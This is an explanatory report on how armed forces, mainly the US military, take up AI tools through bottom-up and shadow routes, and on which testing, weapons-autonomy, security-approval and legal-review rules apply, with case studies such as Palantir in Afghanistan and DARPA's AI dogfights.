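# AI adopted by frontline military users and what it means for safety testing

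## How armed forces test what they buy, and how AI reaches troops by other routes

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to pick out vehicles in drone video, sort intelligence reports, guide small attack drones and draft staff papers. Some of these tools arrive the way a tank or a radio does, through a central office that decides what the troops need, hires a company to build it, tests the result and issues it. Others arrive through bottom-up adoption, meaning that they enter military use through units and individual users, and formal acquisition follows later or not at all. For example, an Army corps shapes a targeting program over years of exercises, a Ukrainian brigade chooses its own drones, and a staff officer puts together an AI assistant without writing code. Bottom-up adoption creates a problem for safety because lawmakers and officials built the American system of military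 testing around equipment that one office specifies, buys and fields once.

### From requirement to fielding

In the United States, buying a new military system usually begins with a requirement, a written statement of what the system must be able to do. An acquisition program becomes a program of record once the Pentagon (the US Department of Defense, which since late 2025 has also called itself the Department of War) approves it and gives it its own line in the defense budget. A program office signs a contract with a manufacturer and writes a master test plan that sets out the performance the system must reach and when officials will decide whether to continue.

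Testing, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV) is the process of finding out whether a system meets its specification and does its job in real use. A system can meet its specification and still fail in use, so there is a stage of testing for each. Developmental testing takes place while engineers are still building the system, to find faults and check it against its specification. The manufacturer may run these tests itself, often on prototypes. In operational testing, ordinary troops use the system in realistic conditions to find out whether it works for its mission. *Pentagon Cuts to DOT&E Could Endanger Troops*, by the Washington watchdog group POGO, describes the legal safeguards for this stage. The manufacturer is barred from taking part, the test items must come off the production line in their final design, and in many cases the Pentagon may build no more than a tenth of the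 planned total until Congress has the results.

The Air Force has long tested aircraft in two phases that do not overlap, developmental and then operational. A design that fails developmental testing goes back to the engineers, and one that fails operational testing goes back to developmental testing, according to the National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023), a study for the Department of the Air Force. A system that passes both goes to the troops. Some years later, when it can perform all its missions, the service declares it fully operational and stops testing it.

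Until 1983, the people who ran weapons programs also oversaw their operational tests. Congress had seen the M16 rifle jam in combat and the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun fail. In 1983 testimony on the reform bill, its audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), repeated its earlier findings that military testing was often not comprehensive, realistic or rigorous. GAO's *Test and Evaluation* (1997) attributes the reform to conflicts of interest that had led to inadequate tests and to new systems that performed poorly in the field. To address this, Congress created the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), which judges major systems independently of those who buy them. DOT&E approves the test plans and reports to the Secretary of Defense and to Congress before full production starts. It has no veto, and the F-35 fighter went ahead despite reports of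 serious deficiencies.

GAO reviewed 13 weapons to see what difference the office had made. Some of the problems the office caught would not have shown up in a laboratory. It insisted that soldiers carry the Javelin anti-tank missile a realistic distance before firing it. Missiles that had been carried then failed to leave the launch tube, and the Army traced the fault to a restraining pin and its wiring. When the Army later made more than 50 design changes and thought technical tests were sufficient, the office demanded another round of testing with troops before full production. Software engineers would call this a regression test, which repeats earlier tests after a change to check that nothing has become worse. The Air Force wanted to postpone a mass parachute drop from the C-17 transport until after the production decision. The office forced the test, which showed that turbulence behind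 aircraft in close formation could make parachutes partly deflate or collapse.

The services complained then, as they do now, that such demands took time and money they did not have. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to shrink from 126 authorized civilian posts to 30. It had climbed back to 45 by September, but the number of programs it oversaw fell from 265 to 173 within a year, according to Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). The office oversaw 15 of the roughly 110 efforts on the "middle tier", a fast-track route for new equipment. GAO concluded in a June 2026 audit that the cuts had reduced the office's capacity to oversee tests, but it identified no fielded system with a defect that the office had missed as a result. Outsiders also have less information because the office removed its public reports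 from its website in the summer of 2026 (Terrill, *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns*, 2026). The separate Pentagon office that oversees responsible use of AI had filled three of its ten posts by February 2026 (Oliverio, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*, 2026). Anyone judging a tool today therefore cannot assume that an independent tester has already examined it.

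### Where AI strains the sequence

Even at full strength, the testing system would fit AI badly. The National Academies committee judged that methods which had served the Air Force well for 70 years fail when testers apply them to AI. Those methods were designed for finished products, but an AI model is never quite finished, because it learned from a particular body of data and conditions change afterward. The committee called it a certainty that models in use will meet conditions absent from their training and behave unexpectedly. The underlying problem is called distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was trained or tested on and the data it meets in use. The remedy is to retrain and update the model, but the earlier test results then describe the old version.

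Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general who was the Pentagon's first AI chief, has said that older command software was upgraded in blocks every couple of years, with a full round of tests for each, while AI updates may come within hours or days. He doubts that every update can go back to a central test facility in wartime, and has suggested that units might have their own qualified AI testers. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Military AI Will Mean Overhauling Test as Well as Tactics* reported his remarks from a 2025 event.

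The Air Combat Evolution program at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, gives some idea of what a live test can add. In August 2020 the program pitted AI agents against one another in simulated F-16s, and the winner then beat an experienced F-16 pilot, also in a simulator. In December 2022 four teams flew their software in the X-62A, a heavily modified two-seat F-16, with a safety pilot on board to take over if anything went wrong. The program's manager, Lt. Col. Ryan Hefron, said in DARPA's *ACE Program’s AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) that the team met no major issues but saw "some differences compared to simulation-based results".

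*First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, reports that the simulations had no rules against overloading the airframe. An agent could therefore in principle win with a turn that would have broken a real jet. Engineers added those rules before the live flights. They then changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 test flights, according to Kohler (2024) in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*. In autumn 2023 the aircraft fought its first practice dogfights against F-16s with human pilots, closing to within 2,000 feet.

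Accounts differ on how badly the agents behaved in the air. Josh Wallin of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, said at the 2025 event that the novel moves that had excited people in simulation were the reasons test pilots "would shut off the autonomy and kill the test". Hefron had said the year before that the pilots never had to take control away from the AI, and the Air Force reported that nobody used the safety switch during the dogfights. Wallin may have meant early test runs, but he named no flight, and Hefron's denial also covered the run-up to the dogfights. Program officials had reason to put the flights in a good light, but they were also in a position to know what happened. Wallin was more careful in writing. CNAS's *Safe and Effective* (2025) warns only that tactics a machine has taught itself can hinder adoption if developers neglect the concerns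 of testers and operators.

The agents flew differently in the aircraft than in the simulator, which had left out something a pilot would take for granted. These were developmental flights with elite test pilots and simulated weapons, not a trial by an ordinary squadron. Later student teams at the same test school tried to reduce the difference between simulated and real flight by training agents on many randomly varied versions of the simulated aircraft, hoping the real one would fall within that range. Aerospace America reported that the teams moved only the best performers to more faithful simulators, and then to about six live flights. A unit that downloads a model has no such series of tests, and usually no safety pilot.

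### Four routes into use

The political scientist Sarah Kreps (2025), in *AI on the Frontline*, distinguishes four modes in which militaries take up AI.

Senior leaders start and sponsor sanctioned programs, which have dedicated funds. Her main example is Project Maven, which gave intelligence analysts software for detecting objects in drone video.

Exercise-driven experimentation tries a tool during a training event, under realistic but controlled conditions. At the Talisman Sabre exercise in 2025, allied forces used ConductorOS, a BigBear.ai product that combines data from many sensors. It is a decision-support system, meaning software that finds, ranks or recommends while a person makes the decision. Kreps cautions that an exercise without an enemy that jams and deceives may make the tool look more capable than it is.

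Updates in theater are changes made to an approved system while troops are fighting with it. Developers of Delta, Ukraine's system for sharing a common picture of the battlefield, added data fusion and automated target recognition during the war, and their updates reached units in days.

That leaves what Kreps calls bottom-up or "shadow" adoption, in which units adapt commercial or open-source tools without going through formal acquisition. Strictly, shadow use means using a tool that nobody with authority has approved, and much bottom-up adoption has some sort of approval. Her examples are weaker here than elsewhere. In one, an American soldier in a Pacific exercise paired a reconnaissance drone with an attack drone to improve targeting, a clever tactic with no evident AI. In another, Ukrainian soldiers coordinated over WhatsApp and Telegram until their government, in September 2024, banned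 Telegram on state-issued devices for fear of Russian exploitation. Both examples show how informal adoption works, but they are little evidence of how much unapproved AI is in use. Public evidence will probably stay thin, because people who use a forbidden tool seldom advertise it.

Project Maven went from training its algorithms to live operational use in under a year. The Maven Smart System, which is targeting and command software, grew out of the project. Palantir is its main developer, and Army users have done much to shape it.

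Ukrainian brigades choose many of their drones, including some with AI guidance, instead of having the defense ministry choose for them. The state provides money and an online catalogue, the Brave1 Market.

User-built AI agents are the newest of the three. On GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for commercial language models, staff who can't program can give a model standing instructions and documents and have it carry out a task in several steps.

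All of these had official backing. Maven had sponsors at the top of the Pentagon, the Ukrainian state built the market where its brigades shop, and the Pentagon hosts the platform on which its staff make agents. Even Delta, by Kreps's account, started as a top-down program with NATO sponsorship. "Bottom-up" is therefore a matter of degree, and it describes who chooses and shapes a tool more than who permits it. Official backing also doesn't guarantee testing. The National Academies committee noted that Maven's capabilities were added to the Air Force's main intelligence system after that system was already in the field, outside the usual acquisition process. It found that the Air Force still had no standard, repeatable process for integrating and testing such additions. A general's enthusiasm is evidence of demand for a tool, but anyone judging its safety has to find out separately which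 tests it went through and which it skipped.

### Why users go around the system

Delay is the most common complaint. In July 2026 GAO put the average time for a major program to deliver a capability at over 12 years. Ships and aircraft account for much of that average and software moves faster, but in both cases a program office fixes the requirement early, and the problem has changed by the time the product arrives. The Pentagon's leaders now make much the same complaint as its users. In August 2025 they ordered an end to the joint process that had vetted requirements for 22 years and returned the task to the services, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Hegseth Cuts JCIDS in Move to Speed Weapons Development*. Hegseth summed up the new policy that November: "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk."

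Software also needs an authorization to operate, which is a security approval, before it may run on a military network. Getting one commonly takes months, which can be longer than the deployment for which a unit wanted the tool, and a substantial update may require another review. The approval is needed because a poorly secured program can expose everything else on the network. But a captain with a deadline will feel the delay more than the risk, and may use a commercial chatbot on a personal phone instead.

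Some needs are visible only to people at the front. A drone crew knows which radio frequencies the enemy is jamming this week, and an intelligence analyst knows which of two databases holds the name they are looking for. A requirements office may learn this only a year later, after several layers of headquarters have summarized it. Users who go around the system are often right about what they need, but it is harder to establish whether the tool they chose meets that need, and an episode from before the current wave of AI shows why.

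### A precedent: Palantir in Afghanistan

In the winter of 2011–12 the 82nd Airborne Division was in southern Afghanistan, where buried homemade bombs were killing American soldiers. The Army's official software for intelligence analysts was the Distributed Common Ground System–Army (DCGS-A), but analysts in the field wanted Palantir, a commercial product they found better at locating the bombs. The New Republic describes a late November 2011 request for Palantir, which would have cost the division $2.5 million. The Army refused and sent more of the official system. An intelligence officer in the division wrote to headquarters: "Palantir actually works. When DCGS actually works, we'll be ready to use it."

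The division had a sponsor, though, in Gen. Raymond Odierno, the Army's chief of staff, who ordered the Army Test and Evaluation Command to assess Palantir in February 2012. The command's report of April 25 praised the software and recommended more of it for Afghanistan. The command then withdrew the report, and recipients were told in a memo to destroy every copy. A replacement dated May omitted that recommendation, another for formal training classes, and a passage on how Palantir let analysts search several databases at once. The Washington Times (2012) obtained the documents and broke the story in July.

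The Army has never denied the switch. In written answers in TheBlaze's *Questions submitted to the U.S. Army* (2014), it said that the new version was meant to reflect Palantir's strengths and weaknesses properly, and that its investigator, Lt. Gen. William Grisoli, had found no attempt to protect the official program. Grisoli cleared everyone involved. Yet according to The Washington Times (November 2012), his report recorded that an official of the Army's intelligence directorate, which backed DCGS-A, complained about the recommendation on May 12, and that the test command announced the withdrawal the next day. Rep. Duncan Hunter, a Marine veteran who had taken up the units' cause, rejected the finding. The motive remains contested, and an in-house inquiry by one officer cannot settle it. But this sequence of events is close to what Congress had in mind in 1983, and the test command, unlike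 the operational test office, belonged to the Army.

Meanwhile, that independent office was evaluating DCGS-A, and its results confirm much of what the soldiers had said. A laboratory test in August and September 2011 found many faults, including an essential failure every 3.8 hours on average, against a requirement of 160 hours. The office still judged the software mature enough to enter production. Then, in May and June 2012, a brigade used it in a realistic field layout at Fort Stewart in Georgia. In the laboratory, a single secured door had separated the top-secret section from the rest. In the field, the two were separated by concertina wire with a guarded entrance, and analysts spent their time walking back and forth because the tool for combining intelligence was on one side and most of the data was on the other. Moving the system into a field camp was enough to make it fail, even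 without any change to the code. DOT&E's *DCGS-A*, the office's 2012 entry on the system, reports that it was not operationally effective, not suitable and not survivable against cyberattack.

The Army removed the top-secret section and fixed the worst security holes, and in December 2012 the official system won approval for full deployment. Officials said they had received 13 requests for Palantir over the previous few years, according to Nextgov's *Army greenlights controversial intelligence system* (2012). Palantir sued the Army over a later round of the program and won a ruling just before the 2016 election, according to Fortune's *Trump, Palantir, and the Battle* (2017). In 2019 it won a contract to redesign DCGS-A, which MuckRock's *Army names Silicon Valley's data mining company Palantir to lead battlefield intelligence* valued at possibly more than $800 million over ten years.

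By then the outsiders' tool had become the official one. In October 2022 the operational test office refused to approve the Army's plan for testing the new version, because it relied on observation, surveys, interviews and screenshots, which could not establish whether the picture on the screen was accurate or complete. The Army ran a lesser test anyway. The results suggested that the analytic tools might work well given good data, but that the system had limited ability to import data from the sources it needed. According to DOT&E's *Distributed Common Ground System*, the Army nevertheless made the software available to its users before formally fielding it. The withdrawn report of April 2012 had also relied on interviews with soldiers. They could reliably report that Palantir was faster and easier to use than what the Army had given them, but not what information it failed to show them.

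## Working out which testing rules apply to a tool already in use

The Pentagon has no single testing rule for AI tools that units find for themselves. The rules that apply depend on what the tool is, such as a system that the department acquires, a weapon that selects targets or software that runs on a military network. A tool can fit several of these categories or none. For each rule, it helps to know what triggers it, what evidence it requires, who signs off and who can waive it. Nearly all of these rules are the Pentagon's own policies, which it can set aside.

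### Operational testing

The Department of Defense's *DoD Instruction 5000.98* (2024) contains the general rules for operational testing, which apply when the department acquires a system. They cover every system that the Pentagon buys through its regular acquisition process, including the urgent, middle-tier and software routes. They also cover "non-standard acquisition systems", with missile defense as the only example. Testers must give trained operators the version that troops will receive, or a representative one, and watch them use it in realistic conditions, including extreme environments, enemy interference and the other equipment that the system has to work with.

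The heads of the services and defense agencies are responsible for testing, and they act through acquisition executives, program managers and test commands such as the one that assessed Palantir in 2012. The operational test office independently reviews the tests only for systems on its oversight list.

A corps's use of a program in several exercises counts in part as testing. Instruction 5000.98 directs testers to make the most of training and exercises, but they must still run an operational test to cover whatever the exercises left unresolved. When they reuse data from combined test events, they also need a formal way of scoring it, which includes rechecking results that later software changes may have made obsolete. It makes sense to recheck exercise results too, since a corps that asks for changes after each exercise is using different software in the next one.

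The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which took effect on the same day in December 2024, adds requirements for AI. The most useful one covers how data is divided between developers and testers. Developers use training data to train a model and validation data to adjust it. Developers and testers share a set of test data, but the testers also keep an independent test set that the developers never see. This set shares no items with the others and includes unfamiliar conditions and faulty inputs. If a vendor quotes an accuracy figure to a unit, the first thing to ask is which kind of data it comes from, because a model may be less accurate on data that differs from its training data (distribution shift).

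The test strategy must also include a "model card", a short document on what the model can and cannot do, and a similar card for its data. The strategy must report precision (the share of the model's detections that are correct) and recall (the share of real objects that it finds). Testers must examine whether operators can predict how the system will behave and react when it does something unexpected. All this requires access to the training data and the model, which the program manager is supposed to secure. A unit that buys a finished product is unlikely to have a contract that grants access to either. The operational test office approves exceptions to the manual for systems on the oversight list, but the manual does not specify who may approve them for other systems.

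A larger gap in the manual's scope is that the December 2024 text does not apply to generative AI, "other advanced types of AI" or reinforcement learning (in which a model learns by trial and error, as DARPA's dogfighting agents did). The operational test office planned to extend the manual when test procedures for these had matured. It was fair to admit then that they had not, but the exclusion leaves out the chatbots and agents that staff now use every day. The text is also slightly inconsistent, because it lists hallucinations (generated content that is nonsensical or unfaithful to its source) among the hazards that test plans must cover.

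A program office that buys a language model must still have it operationally tested, because Instruction 5000.98 does not contain the exclusion, but the office has no AI-specific procedure to follow.

### Who has to start a test

It is unclear whether a drone that a battalion buys with its own money is a "non-standard" acquisition, because Manual 5000.101 does not define the term. Missile defense is a poor guide to its meaning, since it is a huge undertaking with its own agency, budget and program managers, and the Pentagon gave it special acquisition rules. The term could cover only programs of that kind, or it could cover anything the department buys by an unusual route, including the battalion's drone. Neither reading fits a free model that a sergeant downloads or an agent that a staff officer builds on an existing platform, because nobody has acquired anything new.

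Better wording in the manual would not help much by itself. The manual requires a program manager to obtain the training data and decide what will trigger further tests, and a test command to plan and run them. A battalion has no program manager, and the test command may not know that the battalion's tool exists. In principle the head of the service is also responsible, but a service secretary cannot act on a download that nobody has reported. In most cases where units adopt tools themselves, then, the main gap is that no specific person has to start a test. For generative AI, the manual's scope is an additional problem.

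Capacity matters more for tools that do reach a program office. The cuts at the operational test office may have been smaller than the usual starting figure of 126 civilian posts suggests. The posts listed for May 2025 in the appendix to GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) add up to only 89. Even by that count, the office lost about two-thirds of its posts within a month. The land warfare branch, the most likely to examine a tool that soldiers have adopted, went from 19 posts to 4 and had regained only one by January 2026.

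GAO cites several factors behind the office's shorter oversight list, so the job cuts may not fully explain it. Most middle-tier efforts are not on the list, and staff told GAO that the services could use the middle-tier route to avoid some operational and live-fire tests. Staff also said they had taken on programs outside their expertise, and that the risk of troops receiving weapons with undocumented shortcomings had increased. These warnings come from people whose office had just shrunk, and GAO's summary does not document any service choosing the route to avoid tests.

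In May 2025, Hegseth ordered the office to eliminate "non-statutory or redundant functions". He said an internal review had found work there that slowed the delivery of weapons, and estimated the savings at more than $300 million a year. The charge of redundancy has some merit, because each service already has a test command. But those commands belong to the services that want the equipment, a conflict of interest that motivated the 1983 reform.

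The word "non-statutory" matters more for bottom-up adoption because an office that keeps only the oversight the law requires will tend to drop smaller and less conventional programs first. The law requires independent oversight of major programs, and GAO suggested that Congress consider whether an explicit requirement is also needed for the middle tier and other smaller programs.

### Weapons that select or home in on targets

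The rules are stricter if the tool is a weapon, however it reached the unit. The Pentagon first issued its policy on autonomy in weapons in November 2012 (Congressional Research Service, 2026), and the current public version is the Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). The directive requires developmental and operational testing "regardless of the acquisition pathway", and whether or not the operational test office oversees the weapon.

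Under the directive, an autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon is meant to engage only targets that an operator has selected, although it may find and track them by itself and steer itself on the final approach.

The directive excludes unarmed platforms, cyber tools and munitions that the operator guides by hand. The last exclusion seems to cover an ordinary attack drone that a pilot steers into its target by video. If the unit then adds a module that locks on to the target and flies the last stretch alone, the drone becomes a semi-autonomous weapon and needs testing. If the module can also pick the target, the drone becomes an autonomous weapon. Either change may take only a software update or a few hundred dollars' worth of electronics.

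Tests must show that the weapon works as expected against an enemy who adapts to it, and that it stays within the time and area the commander intended. If it cannot stay within those limits, it must end the engagement or ask the operator for further input. Testers must also confirm that engineers can quickly reprogram the AI on new data. The directive requires a design that lets commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and the appropriate level has to be argued case by case. It does not require a human in the loop, though people often assume it does.

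Autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff sign both times. The third official is the under secretary for research and engineering before development, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment before fielding. Semi-autonomous weapons and some defensive systems under an operator's supervision, such as those that shoot down incoming missiles, do not need this review. An approved weapon must be reviewed again if its algorithms, targets or intended environment change so much that it no longer fits the approval. Units that keep retraining a guidance model could reach that point without noticing.

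"Fielding" means putting a weapon into operational use, however it was acquired. It does not include tests, exercises or experiments, so a unit can test an autonomous weapon at a training range without the second approval. Once the unit takes that weapon on an operation, it has fielded it, even if nobody has formally bought it. Unlike the testing rules, Directive 3000.09 also places a duty on the people who use the weapons. The heads of the combatant commands, who direct operations in a region or a field such as cyberspace, must make sure that nobody uses or modifies a weapon in a way that needs senior approval without getting it.

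In cases of urgent military need, the deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review. The waiver covers only the approvals and the guidelines for granting them. The separate duties to test the weapon and review its legality still apply, so an assessor told that a drone has "a 3000.09 waiver" should still ask for the test results.

Outsiders cannot tell how often the review takes place. A Pentagon spokesperson said in 2019 that no weapon had yet needed to go through it. As Breaking Defense (2023) pointed out, either no program had met the criteria or the Pentagon had granted waivers. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reported that, after the 2023 revision, officials would not discuss which weapons the review had covered or would cover.

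### Why targeting software can fall outside

Decision-support software may influence who gets killed as much as a drone's guidance does and still fall outside Directive 3000.09, which excludes autonomous or semi-autonomous systems "that are not weapon systems". The directive uses the definition of a weapon system in the Pentagon's dictionary, which covers weapons and the related equipment and personnel they need to operate. Fire-control software in a tank is clearly part of a weapon system, but it is much harder to say whether the definition covers a program at a headquarters that sorts intelligence and recommends targets to people, who then pass them to an artillery unit or aircraft.

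A tool's function alone doesn't determine whether it needs weapons testing. The definition of a semi-autonomous weapon expressly includes weapon systems that cue potential targets to an operator or rank targets already selected, so the same ranking algorithm could require weapons testing inside a missile launcher but not at a headquarters. A lawyer might argue that the headquarters program is "related equipment" for the launchers it serves, though a program that serves many weapons looks less like part of any one of them.

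*Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, argues for treating the whole chain of software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike as a weapon system in its own right. The rules for weapon systems would then cover tools that shape an attack before any weapon moves. They could also cover a great deal of mapping and intelligence software, which would add to the workload of the few people left to review it. A definition based on whether the software nominates targets would be easier to apply than one covering everything that leads up to a strike.

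Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, prefers updating the existing definitions to writing new ones. In the meantime, a decision-support system that falls outside the directive can still be subject to other rules. Instruction 5000.98 applies if a program office acquires the system, and the system needs a security approval if it runs on a military network.

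### The update ordered in June 2026

President Trump's National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 of June 5, 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days, until September 3, to update the directive and ordered yearly reviews after that. No new version appears to be public as of early December, so people outside the Pentagon can't yet say what the update changes, and the January 2023 text is still the one to use. The Pentagon may have issued guidance internally, so a unit preparing to use a weapon should ask its legal office.

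The memorandum gives some idea of the revision's direction. In a letter to Hegseth a week after its signing, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) quoted its aims of removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and adapting commercial or open-source AI. He worried that a rushed revision would compress testing. He asked how the new directive would prevent friendly fire caused by decision-support systems' recommendations as well as by weapons, and whether an adversary might manipulate a hastily fielded system into hitting the wrong people so that the host country would restrict American forces. Some senators would rather put part of the directive's testing rules into law, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*.

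Other parts of the memorandum are relevant to commercial software. It calls for standard methods of testing "high-security AI systems", according to Small Wars Journal (2026). It also directs agencies to ensure that nobody can, without prior approval, disable, degrade or modify an AI system that troops depend on, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026). If agencies enforce this, a vendor will find it harder to replace a model without telling its military users. But whoever approves the new version could still do so without testing it on those users' work.

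### Security approval and the new software rules

The authorization to operate applies to software with or without AI. A senior official, the authorizing official, reviews a security plan, an assessment of the protective measures and a list of known weaknesses with a schedule for fixing them. The official then decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and can attach conditions or a time limit to the approval. An official in a hurry can accept more risk, so a waiver is usually unnecessary. The approval is weak evidence that the software's answers are correct.

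An agent on GenAI.mil normally runs under the platform's approval, so the staff officer who builds it does not need to apply for a separate one. That makes sense for security, since the agent uses the platform's servers and accounts, but it also means that creating an agent does not prompt anyone to examine it.

The Pentagon's September 2026 instruction on "Accelerated Mission Software" comes closer to a testing rule for such tools. It requires the services and agencies to work out the risks of each AI-enabled capability for its particular use, according to *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (Harper, 2026). Before deployment they must verify that the capability's performance benchmarks and risk controls are sufficient, and they must keep monitoring the benchmarks afterward. Software teams must also record which models, versions and significant datasets they used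 to generate or test software. A human has to approve any AI-written change to functions critical to safety or security.

How much of this applies to a user-built agent depends on what counts as a capability. Manual 5000.101 defines an AI-enabled system as any tool or utility that uses AI even in part. If officials read the September instruction as broadly, every agent needs a risk assessment before anyone relies on it. A service whose staff build hundreds of agents would probably have to assess them in groups, perhaps by task. If officials read the instruction narrowly, as a rule for software teams, user-built agents are again not covered.

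Harper also reports a ban on entering non-public code, configuration scripts, schematics or documentation into generative AI that the department neither hosts nor has approved. The ban covers a good deal of shadow use and may also keep it hidden, because anyone who reports a useful but forbidden tool admits to a violation.

### Legal review of new weapons

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires member states to determine whether using a new weapon, means or method of warfare would break international law in some or all circumstances. This duty to review applies when a state studies, develops, acquires or adopts the weapon. The word "adopts" fits bottom-up adoption better than anything in the American testing rules, since a brigade can adopt a weapon without a formal program. Ukraine, Britain and most other European states are bound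 by the treaty. It contains no waiver for urgent need. However, each state decides who carries out the review and on what evidence, and doesn't have to publish the result.

The United States signed the protocol but never ratified it, so it conducts legal reviews under its own policy. Directive 3000.09 requires the services to get a legal review of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons before acquiring or modifying them. Weapons in the senior review need a preliminary legal review before formal development and another before fielding, in coordination with the Pentagon's general counsel. A unit that loads a new target-recognition model onto an approved drone may well have modified a weapon and therefore need another legal review.

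Legal review also depends on testing. A lawyer has to judge, for example, whether troops can direct the weapon at a specific military target. For a self-guiding drone, that depends on how often it mistakes a tractor for an armored vehicle. Without test results, the lawyer has only the manufacturer's description. Decision-support software also complicates legal review, because states disagree about whether software that recommends targets is a "means or method of warfare" or just an aid to the people who choose them. Either way, a commander who acts on a recommendation is still bound by the law of war.

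### What the Barrier Removal Board may waive

Hegseth's January 2026 AI strategy created a Barrier Removal Board that can waive requirements not set by statute. The strategy lists testing and certification, security authorizations, data sharing and contracting among the barriers to faster use of AI. It also set a goal of making new commercial models available to the military within 30 days of public release. The strategy reflects the view that delay endangers troops more than imperfect testing does.

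The board cannot waive an act of Congress, so major weapon programs must still complete operational testing before full production. But a tool adopted by frontline users is almost never a major program. The duties that apply to it come from instructions, manuals and directives, which are the kind of requirement the board can waive. It is less clear whether the board could waive the senior review of autonomous weapons, because the directive gives the deputy secretary the power to do so.

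A waiver at least records who made the decision, which shadow use does not. Anyone who takes over a tool under a waiver should get the waiver in writing and check which requirement it lifts, and for which version and use. A waiver of testing lets a unit proceed without evidence, so the next unit should not mistake it for a test result.

The table shows which American rules apply for each of the main ways a tool reaches its users. Directive 3000.09 and legal review also apply to any weapon with autonomous or semi-autonomous functions, whichever row it is in.

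| Route | Duties triggered | Evidence usually missing |
|---|---|---|
| Software shaped in exercises | Authorization to operate; Instruction 5000.98 once a program office acquires it; Manual 5000.101 if it uses the kinds of AI that the manual covers | Results for the current version; tests on data the developer has not seen; trials against an enemy who jams and deceives |
| Unit purchase, such as a drone | Instruction 5000.98 if the purchase counts as an acquisition; authorization to operate if it connects to a military network | Access to the model and its training data; failure rates in local conditions; a named person who must arrange tests |
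| Licensed commercial model | Authorization to operate; September 2026 checks on risk and performance; Instruction 5000.98 if a program office buys it, but not Manual 5000.101 if it is generative | Performance on the unit's own tasks; a comparison of old and new versions |
| User-built agent | The host platform's authorization; September 2026 checks if the agent counts as an AI-enabled capability | Any test of the agent as a whole, with its instructions and documents; a record of the model version behind it |
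| Shadow use | The ban on entering non-public code and technical documents into unapproved AI; no practical trigger for a test until someone reports the tool | Nearly everything, starting with a record of who uses the tool and for what |

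## Listing and ranking the tools that troops buy, download or build

These rules do little about a tool that nobody in charge has heard of. An assessor therefore needs a list of the tools people are using before testing them. The list will usually be too long to test in full, so the assessor also needs a way to decide what to examine first.

### Finding out what is in use

Network records are the easiest place to start. Traffic logs show which chatbots people reach from government computers, and a scan of those computers can find AI models installed on them. The operator of a platform such as GenAI.mil can also list who built each agent and how often people open it. But network records don't cover a chatbot on a personal phone, or a guidance module on a drone that never connects to a military network.

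Purchase-card records can help identify some of the tools that units buy. Units use these government charge cards for small purchases, and the statements show the seller, date and amount, so a clerk can search them for drone makers, electronics shops and software subscriptions. The search will miss tools that are free, donated or bought with a soldier's own money.

Somebody has to ask troops about the rest, and people who have broken a rule need a reason to answer. Army bases already run amnesty programs that let soldiers hand in stray ammunition without questions. A commander could do the same for software by promising not to punish anyone who reports an unapproved tool, and what they use it for, within a month. The promise can cover only what the commander has the power to forgive, which probably excludes a leak of classified information. If a tool is removed as soon as someone reports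 it, and nothing replaces it, few others will come forward.

Comparing two lists of tools gives a rough estimate of how many are missing from both. Ecologists estimate fish populations in much the same way. Suppose network logs show 40 tools in a brigade and an amnesty turns up 30, with 12 on both lists. The logs include 12 of the 30 reported tools, or 40%. If they include the same share of all tools, the brigade has about 100, and 42 of them are on neither list. This assumes that a tool on one list is no more or less likely to be on the other. The true number is likely to be higher, because a chatbot that someone uses on a personal phone and would rather not discuss will probably be missing from both.

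### The services' own chatbots

The Air Force Research Laboratory released a chatbot called NIPRGPT, named after the military's unclassified network, in June 2024. Leaders wanted airmen to have an approved tool so that airmen would not put sensitive data into public ones. The chatbot had more than 80,000 users within three months and 700,000 by the time it was shut down, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Shutting Down AI Chatbot NIPRGPT*.

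An officer who worked on the Army's CamoGPT recalls in Edge Conditions' *Three Rules for AI Integration* that it began as one soldier's side project and grew to have tens of thousands of daily users. An Army spokesperson said in DefenseScoop's *Army's CamoGPT won't be phased out* (2026) that the experimental tool caught on because the Army had no official platform to offer. Tradewinds, a Pentagon marketplace for AI products, lists CamoGPT as a prototype at technology readiness level 4. On the Pentagon's nine-level scale, that normally means that a technology works in a laboratory.

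Approval meant different things in different services. The Army blocked NIPRGPT from its networks in April 2025 over cybersecurity and data governance, although the tool had an authorization to operate, which the Department of the Air Force's *NIPRGPT Cybersecurity FAQ* (2025) confirmed that July. The Marine Corps authorized CamoGPT and one other chatbot but warned that both were experimental and could produce "entirely incorrect results". Its *Communicating the Availability of Authorized NIPR and SIPR LLM Capabilities* made users responsible for having a human check the output. A list of tools should therefore record who approved each one and for what, since an "approved" tool may still be experimental or blocked by another service.

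The Air Force closed NIPRGPT on December 31, 2025. Users lost their chat histories and shared workspaces, and DefenseScoop reported that the Air Force had provided no export tool. People who had built routines around the chatbot had to rebuild them in another tool with a different model, and much of the evidence of what they had used it for was lost. The Army kept CamoGPT as a research platform, partly for testing agents.

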